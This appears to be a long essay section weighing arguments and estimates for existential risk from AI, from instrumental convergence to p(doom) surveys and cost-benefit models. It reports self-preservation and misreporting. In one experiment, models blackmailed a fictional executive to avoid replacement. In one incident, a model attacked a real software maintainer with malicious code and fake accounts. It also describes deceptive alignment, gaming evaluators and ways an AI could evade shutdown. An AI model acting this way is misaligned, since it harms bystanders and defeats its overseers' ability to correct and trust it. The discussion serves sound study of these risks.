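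The result is less alarming than it sounds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the agents AI companies train are rarely optimal, and that most real tasks involve hidden information, which their theorems leave out. They had not worked out when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others. They also note that designers do not pick rewards at random and usually try to specify good ones, so a result about most possible rewards tells us little about the ones designers will choose. They reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't establish it.

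### Useful things that nobody pursues

David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, objects that Bostrom conflates two claims in his statement of instrumental convergence. The weaker claim is that power would help agents with many different goals, and the stronger is that such agents are likely to pursue it. Gallow uses himself as an example of the difference. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

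Defenders sometimes reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right in principle, but some drawbacks, such as the risk of failure, would shrink as an agent became more capable, whatever it wanted.

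Gallow then tests the stronger claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what she would choose. For any two options, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Some biases appear when there are more options or several decisions in a row:

- Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages are rarely extreme, so a sure thing is more often the best option available (and more often the worst). In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three options, the chances that Sia picks each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
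- She leans towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted.
- She leans towards choices that give her more choices later.

He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. If Sia were a very disruptive agent, protecting her own life might leave more to chance than ending it. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

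Gallow's conclusion is consistent with the robot example. A random robot is as likely to prefer switching off to the kitchen as the reverse, but three-quarters of random robots avoid switching off, because they would choose it only if they preferred it to all three rooms. A first step that keeps many good outcomes open can be part of most agents' best plans even if no single plan is more likely than the others to be best.

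Gallow's most doubtful assumption is that knowing how much Sia likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes any other. Real goals aren't like that, since an agent that wants a million paper clips would probably also be pleased with a million and one. If an agent wants more of almost anything, extra resources improve its prospects across a vast range of outcomes at once, so its bias towards gathering them should be stronger than Gallow found. In an online discussion of his draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defended the assumption as the most natural reading of the orthogonality thesis and asked critics which distribution of desires they had in mind instead. No formula can supply that distribution, because an AI's goals will come from its training rather than a random draw. Mathematics about random goals therefore cannot settle the dispute either way, and Gallow himself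 ends by calling for more careful empirical work.

Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author also question part of the thesis in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right for an agent that simply changes its mind. It is less reassuring if engineers plan to retrain an AI tomorrow, because the AI still has its old goal today and can act on it.

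In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Someone who says that money promotes most goals might mean that it makes success more likely, but they must then specify what alternative they are comparing it with. Acquiring gold makes an agent richer than it was, but may leave it no closer to its goal than if it had spent the time another way.

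### Goals that nobody chose

Current versions of the argument depend mainly on the premise that developers cannot instil the goals they intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, brought this premise to a wide readership in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

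They start from how companies make modern AI. Engineers write a training procedure rather than writing goals into the model directly. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves in ways that score well, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI describes such systems as "grown" rather than designed, and distinguishes two resulting problems. Outer alignment is choosing the right goal, which King Midas failed to do. Inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because the choice of goal matters only if developers can instil it.

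The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it did not produce people who care about doing so above all else. For example, it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to good food on the savannah and now leads us to junk food. Similarly, training might produce an AI that wants things that went along with high scores during training but no longer match what its makers wanted once it has new options, and a superintelligence would have a great many of those.

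Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made a more technical case in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). In their account, a model first learns that it can earn more reward by exploiting its evaluators' mistakes. As it becomes more capable, it also learns about its own situation, including that it is an AI in training and what its evaluators look for. It may develop goals that apply well beyond the tasks it was trained on, and then become deceptively aligned, behaving well only until it has enough power. They present this as a plausible result of training methods like today's. Their account is easier to test than the analogy with evolution because researchers can look for the abilities it describes.

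The analogy has weaknesses. Unlike evolution, developers can examine a partly trained model, change its training and try again. They can also train it directly on what they want. MIRI concedes that training is much less random than natural selection, but says both build up simple solutions step by step. People also still love their children, so human goals have not departed completely from what evolution selected for. Present models mostly do what users ask, which was not obvious in advance.

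MIRI replies that training has changed the models' surface behaviour without deeply instilling the intended goals. People keep finding prompts that get round models' safeguards, which is some evidence that good behaviour can be shallow. But nobody can test MIRI's claim if they count bad behaviour as proof of misalignment and dismiss good behaviour as superficial or deceptive. The claim would be much stronger if MIRI predicted how good behaviour will break down as models become more capable.

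Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers would not get a second chance, just as nobody can repair a space probe after launch. MIRI calls this single chance the "first critical try" and argues that some of the relevant problems do not appear in weaker systems. The argument is weaker if AI improves smoothly enough for developers to practise on earlier models, as Google DeepMind assumes in its safety plan, but they will still eventually have to rely on a model capable of taking over.

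### Checkpoints

Pinker's answer to a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "Don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues develop this into what they call the checkpoints argument. In this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these checkpoints.

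A version by Blake Richards and colleagues, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, concentrates on dependence. An AI needs electricity, chips and data centres, and people supply them, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until the whole economy ran without them. Pinker adds that making faster chips takes factories with materials from all over the world, and that without human cooperation an AI would be a brain in a vat. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

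Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it could copy itself to other computers beforehand. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would be disastrous.

Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, but real systems may not fit that definition. They may be superhuman at hacking and mediocre at politics, and even a perfect planner has to wait for factories to be built. Still, an AI's dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than Richards and colleagues suggest. An AI that needed people for ten years would have a reason to behave well for that long, and people would probably put it in charge of more during that time. People could also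 lose their influence gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without any AI seizing power.

Swoboda and colleagues consider it more promising to avoid building a dangerous system, but this works only if people recognise that they are about to build one and everyone able to build one holds back. The danger may be hard to recognise because new models have often shown abilities their makers did not predict, and tools for inspecting a network can produce explanations that look right but are wrong. Competition also gives companies a motive to play down the danger, and none of them heeded the 2023 call for a pause.

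Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model shows that a company can stop at a checkpoint, at least briefly, but not that every company would. Pinker also used to rely on AI progress being slow. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that it was slow enough to leave "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". Slow progress is now much harder to count on, because METR's time horizons are doubling every few months.

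### Blackmail in a fictional office

Experiments can test parts of the argument on current models. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, the model had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It read that the firm was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system with different goals. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair.

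Many models threatened to expose him. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and chose it anyway. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. In other versions of the set-up, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the firm's could be enough to make some models act against the firm.

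The experiment bears directly on LeCun and Zador's argument, because the models acted to prevent their replacement even though nobody had given them a survival instinct. However, the models learned from an enormous amount of writing by people, who did evolve such an instinct. A model may have learned from fiction how a cornered character uses a compromising email. The behaviour would be no less harmful to the victim, but it would be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, which is supposed to follow from pursuing almost any goal.

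Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. It left the model few other ways to keep its job and made the means of blackmail conspicuous, so the percentages don't measure how often models would do this at work. They knew of no case in real use at the time. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This difference makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting for the researchers, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives it.

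### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains it. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic's own assessment described the model's behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty".

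The institute then replayed the scenario with changes. It told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. This is a small example of a model understanding a value without acting on it, a distinction that matters in the dispute over orthogonality. It also counts against the hope that a model will behave well as long as it knows what people want.

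Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

The incident is weaker evidence that models have dangerous goals of their own. An AI that harms a bystander while trying too hard to complete an exercise is misaligned, since nobody wanted the harm, but it need not have a plan that lasts beyond the exercise. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns systems that keep pursuing a goal over years and against opposition. But Omohundro's chess robot was dangerous even without a secret ambition, because it pursued an ordinary goal without regard for anything else.

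### Can training remove the failures?

More encouraging evidence came the next month, when Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic do alignment research. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models and reduced them. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

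This counts against the most pessimistic version of the premise about instilling goals, which says that training can do little to improve how a model behaves. It also lends some support to OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment plan, which relied on AI to do alignment research. If alignment research speeds up along with capabilities research, people may have more time to correct mistakes than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

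But the agents had a way to measure each of the ten failures, so they could try many ideas and keep what worked. Nobody has such a measure for a goal that a model conceals until it is powerful enough to act. A method that lowers the score for deception might make a model more honest, or might train it to deceive only in ways the measurement misses, and a superintelligence could presumably find many more such ways than a small open model could. Researchers can check some of this now by training a model to hide a goal and seeing whether a colleague who doesn't know the goal can find and remove it. They can't yet check whether a method that works on such a model would still work on one that understands the method better than they do.

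## How likely is catastrophe, and what do the estimates mean?

The premises about AI's abilities and goals are all uncertain, so they can support only a probability. People in the field call their estimate a "p(doom)", and these estimates vary widely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 50 per cent and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, as about 80 per cent. Pinker points out that Alexander's own estimates have ranged from one in five to one in three.

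These numbers often describe different events. Kokotajlo's is the chance that AI kills everyone, while Amodei's is the chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led the early work on human feedback at OpenAI, gave a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave 22 per cent to an AI takeover, and 46 per cent to humanity irreversibly damaging its future in some way within those ten years. Any of the three could be quoted as his p(doom). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, a more urgent warning but one without a number.

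### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and split the question into six steps. The systems he considered outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

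| Step, by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier steps hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
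| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith chose 65 per cent for the first step in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Someone who now considers that step nearly certain, and changes nothing else, gets about 8 per cent. Also doubling the third step to 80 per cent gives about 16 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

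In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Greater confidence in the first step could not explain the whole increase, so he must also have become more worried about at least one of the later steps, or about routes to catastrophe that the six steps don't cover.

Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's safety plan, put his own numbers on Carlsmith's six steps before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent, then decided he had underrated the fourth step and moved to about 4 per cent. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both men used the same six steps.

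### Does multiplying the steps bias the answer?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who had watched Trump clear three hurdles should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, and raised his chances at the other three. In the same way, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, safeguards would have failed badly. People find it hard to imagine such a world fully when they choose a probability for the next step.

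The number of steps in the argument also affects the estimate. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so they may give a step 80 per cent when 98 would be more accurate. Three steps at 80 per cent multiply to 51 per cent, and ten multiply to 11 per cent.

Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, objected to this approach and preferred to ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This can reverse the result. If safety takes six successes and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all six is only 26 per cent. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the simpler complaint that a 5 per cent chance of disaster means being 95 per cent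 confident there won't be one.

Carlsmith accepts that splitting a claim into steps can mislead, but replies that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to happen. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. The match is a weak test because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions. He considers 5 per cent a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, since one could happen without all six steps, and would add a percentage point or two for this. But he also suspects that such specific stories about the future are usually wrong, and admits that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

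The objections show that the estimate depends partly on how the argument is laid out. They don't show that the true probability is higher, because a list of things that must go right is just as open to bias as a list of things that must go wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people. For its 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. About half, chosen at random, gave their probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent among the 1,321 who answered. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high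 numbers.

The other researchers answered slightly different questions. One version added a limit of a hundred years, and its median was also 5 per cent. Another asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 per cent. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, since a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI is only one kind of AI catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all kinds together. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

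AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that 1,580 researchers took part, that over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72 per cent wanted more priority for AI safety research. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave a chance that high, depending on the question. Concern may have grown, but Alexander does not say which question his figure comes from, and the 2023 figure was already 51 per cent on the question about control. The 2024 respondents had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026.

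Critics suspect that worried people were more willing to answer the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in 2023 because of how the survey framed its questions. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent.

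That last result is good evidence that the 5 per cent figure did not come from people who were strongly worried about AI. It also suggests that expertise had little effect on the figure, since people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else. The survey does refute the idea that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, which AI Impacts says is its main use.

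A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. Before the talks at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate was 50.5 per cent.

In a study published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagree. They fell roughly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who find the danger implausible may see little reason to read about it. Even so, 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

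For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics doubted explosive growth more than staff at the leading companies did. Company staff see the strongest models first, but they also work with people who expect those models to have enormous effects.

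### Experts against superforecasters

Researchers who build AI may have no special skill at predicting its effects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The two groups' forecasts about AI barely converged. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 and about 2 per cent.

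The institute then brought together 22 people from the two extremes for a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was independent evaluators concluding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance of AI doing humanity severe harm and the concerned group 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm.

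The superforecasters' record on that subject is poor. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups' estimates were much too low, but forecasting mathematics contests well does not make someone right about extinction.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the risks under two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people within five years.

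| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who moves from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should thus estimate the risk this century to be about five times as high. But the question is not quite about existential risk, because it includes disasters from which humanity recovers and leaves out a takeover that disempowers everyone but kills few people.

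Estimates are higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower, and they are not always consistent. The same panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and at most a 25 per cent chance by 2031. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would exceed 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but people who rate risks one at a time may well imply a total that few of them would accept.

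### Do the numbers mean anything?

Pinker responded to Alexander's estimate by calling such numbers "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Carlsmith had already written in a footnote that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argues that we cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a tiny probability for an event like a catastrophe from superintelligence is essentially a report of someone's confidence. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* discusses this passage. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, but there are no comparable cases from which to estimate how often superintelligence ends badly.

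A report of confidence can be informative even for one-off events such as elections. Some forecasters are reliable in the sense that things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified such people by having them make precise predictions with deadlines and waiting to see whether they came true. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this does not work well when the prediction is the death of everyone. Forecasters can build a record only on smaller and nearer events, and nobody knows how far skill at predicting those carries over to predicting extinction.

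Tetlock is now part of a project that tries to narrow the gap by having AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check the forecasts for smaller disasters. The systems forecast a less than 0.5 per cent chance of the largest disaster, the death of about a tenth of humanity, by 2030, and a less than 5 per cent chance by 2050.

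Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered that people might want that power in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could not have saved the company. A bare p(doom) has the same fault, because it doesn't show which failure to prevent. Carlsmith's calculation is more useful here, because two people who reach different totals can find the step they disagree on.

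The case for using numbers anyway is that people have to act. AI Impacts argues that every policy already relies on a guess about the future. A government that lets a company train a stronger model is treating the risk as low enough, whether or not anyone has written down a figure. Carlsmith adds that a phrase like "significant risk" hides disagreement, because one person may mean 1 per cent by it and another 40. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a view someone could hold whether they put the risk at 1 or 40 per cent.

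Expensive measures need more precise risk estimates than cheap ones. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. That would be a reduction of two percentage points by the estimate of the concerned group in the institute's follow-up, but only about a hundredth of a percentage point by the sceptics' estimate. Both groups might accept a cheap rule on reporting incidents, but they would probably disagree about a long and expensive pause, and no existing survey or calculation is reliable enough to settle that disagreement.

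We can also use a rough number to work out what a policy would have to do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats loss of control as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. In one of the AI Futures Project's worked examples, the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed race to superintelligence is 75 per cent, so H is about 1.39. Halving that hazard would still leave a probability of 50 per cent.

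In this model, part of the risk comes from training each stronger system, because nobody yet knows its properties. That part depends on how far capabilities advance rather than how quickly. Taking twice as long to reach the same level would reduce it only if researchers used the extra time to make the systems safer. This holds whether the starting estimate is 75 per cent or 5 per cent.

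## From a real risk to the top priority

To get from "the risk is real" to "it deserves priority", people usually compare expected values. They multiply how much good an outcome would do by its probability, and favour the work that does the most good on average for the money.

Effective altruists split this comparison into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how little people already spend on it, which matters because an extra million dollars is a much larger percentage increase for a small field than for a large one. An enormous problem can be a poor choice if nobody knows how to make progress on it, or if work on it is already well funded.

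### A worked example

If a $1 billion programme removed one thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI, and that risk were 5 per cent, the programme would lower it to 4.995 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved would be 8 billion × 0.05 × 0.001, or 400,000. That average comes from a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving everyone, so the programme would almost certainly save nobody.

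The table repeats the calculation for a risk of 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, and for a risk of one in a million. It then adds future people, who will never live if humanity dies out. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts their number at 100 trillion in its most cautious estimate, which is how many people would live on Earth over about a million years if the population stayed at 10 billion.

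| Risk | Present lives saved | Cost per life | Lives saved, with future people | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400,000 | $2,500 | 5 billion | 20 cents |
| 0.12% | 9,600 | $104,000 | 120 million | $8 |
| One in a million | 8 | $125 million | 100,000 | $10,000 |

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with mosquito nets costs about $4,000, while American government agencies will approve safety rules that cost around $10 million per life saved. At a 5 per cent risk, the programme saves more present lives per dollar than the nets do. At 0.12 per cent, a donor who counts only present lives should buy nets, but a government should still fund the programme. At one in a million, neither should fund it for the sake of present lives alone, but the government should if it also counts future people.

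The priority claim compares existential risk with other AI problems, which is harder than comparing it with malaria. People harmed by AI today more often lose a job or their savings than their lives, so the comparison requires deciding how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly. Our supercluster of galaxies has roughly ten trillion stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades of delay would waste only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. By his calculation, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

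Greaves and MacAskill used this line of thought to defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They estimated how many lives a society would save, on average, by spending $100 in different ways. Their higher estimates of the future population allow for settling space and for conscious digital minds.

| Use of $100 | 100 trillion future lives | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
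|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the most cautious estimates, only AI safety is more cost-effective than malaria bed nets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would remove 1 per cent of that risk. They consider both numbers very conservative.

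On those numbers, $1 billion would save 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. That is three times the cost with nets, so a donor who accepts these numbers has to care about future people to prefer AI safety. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* makes this point about AI safety in general. A commenter replied that reducing existential risk by a full percentage point for under $234 billion would save present lives more cheaply than the best global health charities.

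Counting future people also requires moral premises that many reject. Some philosophers think that improving people's lives is good but that creating more happy people is not, in which case the lives that extinction prevents are no loss to anyone. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover might leave a vast population whose lives could go well or badly, which matters on most ethical views. They concede that their argument fails if well-being matters less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting.

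### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think the longtermist argument justifies too much for a democracy to adopt it. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation, and voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

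Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

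This is a better argument for preventing catastrophes in general than for putting AI first. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest of their proposed spending goes on pandemics. But the AI work costs so little that, on the same assumptions, its benefits would cover its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than America's annual GDP per head.

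How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption is the product of three numbers:

- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent (he suggests at least 0.01);
- the risk itself (1 per cent);
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption (180).

The product is about 1.8 per cent. Jones's fuller calculation assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of a 1 per cent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 per cent.

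Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. If only people alive today count, the optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 65 per cent of the simulations it was at least 1 per cent of GDP, which for the United States is about $290 billion a year. In 33 per cent it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. The results do not show that the money should go to alignment research in particular. The cost of Covid came mostly from people stopping what they were doing, and a society might also reduce the risk from AI by stopping some activities.

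*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reports that even at a 1 per cent risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid doom. They call the present underinvestment in safety "colossal". But their figure assumes that the sacrifice would make people certain to be safe, which no available measure can guarantee. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have to help them.

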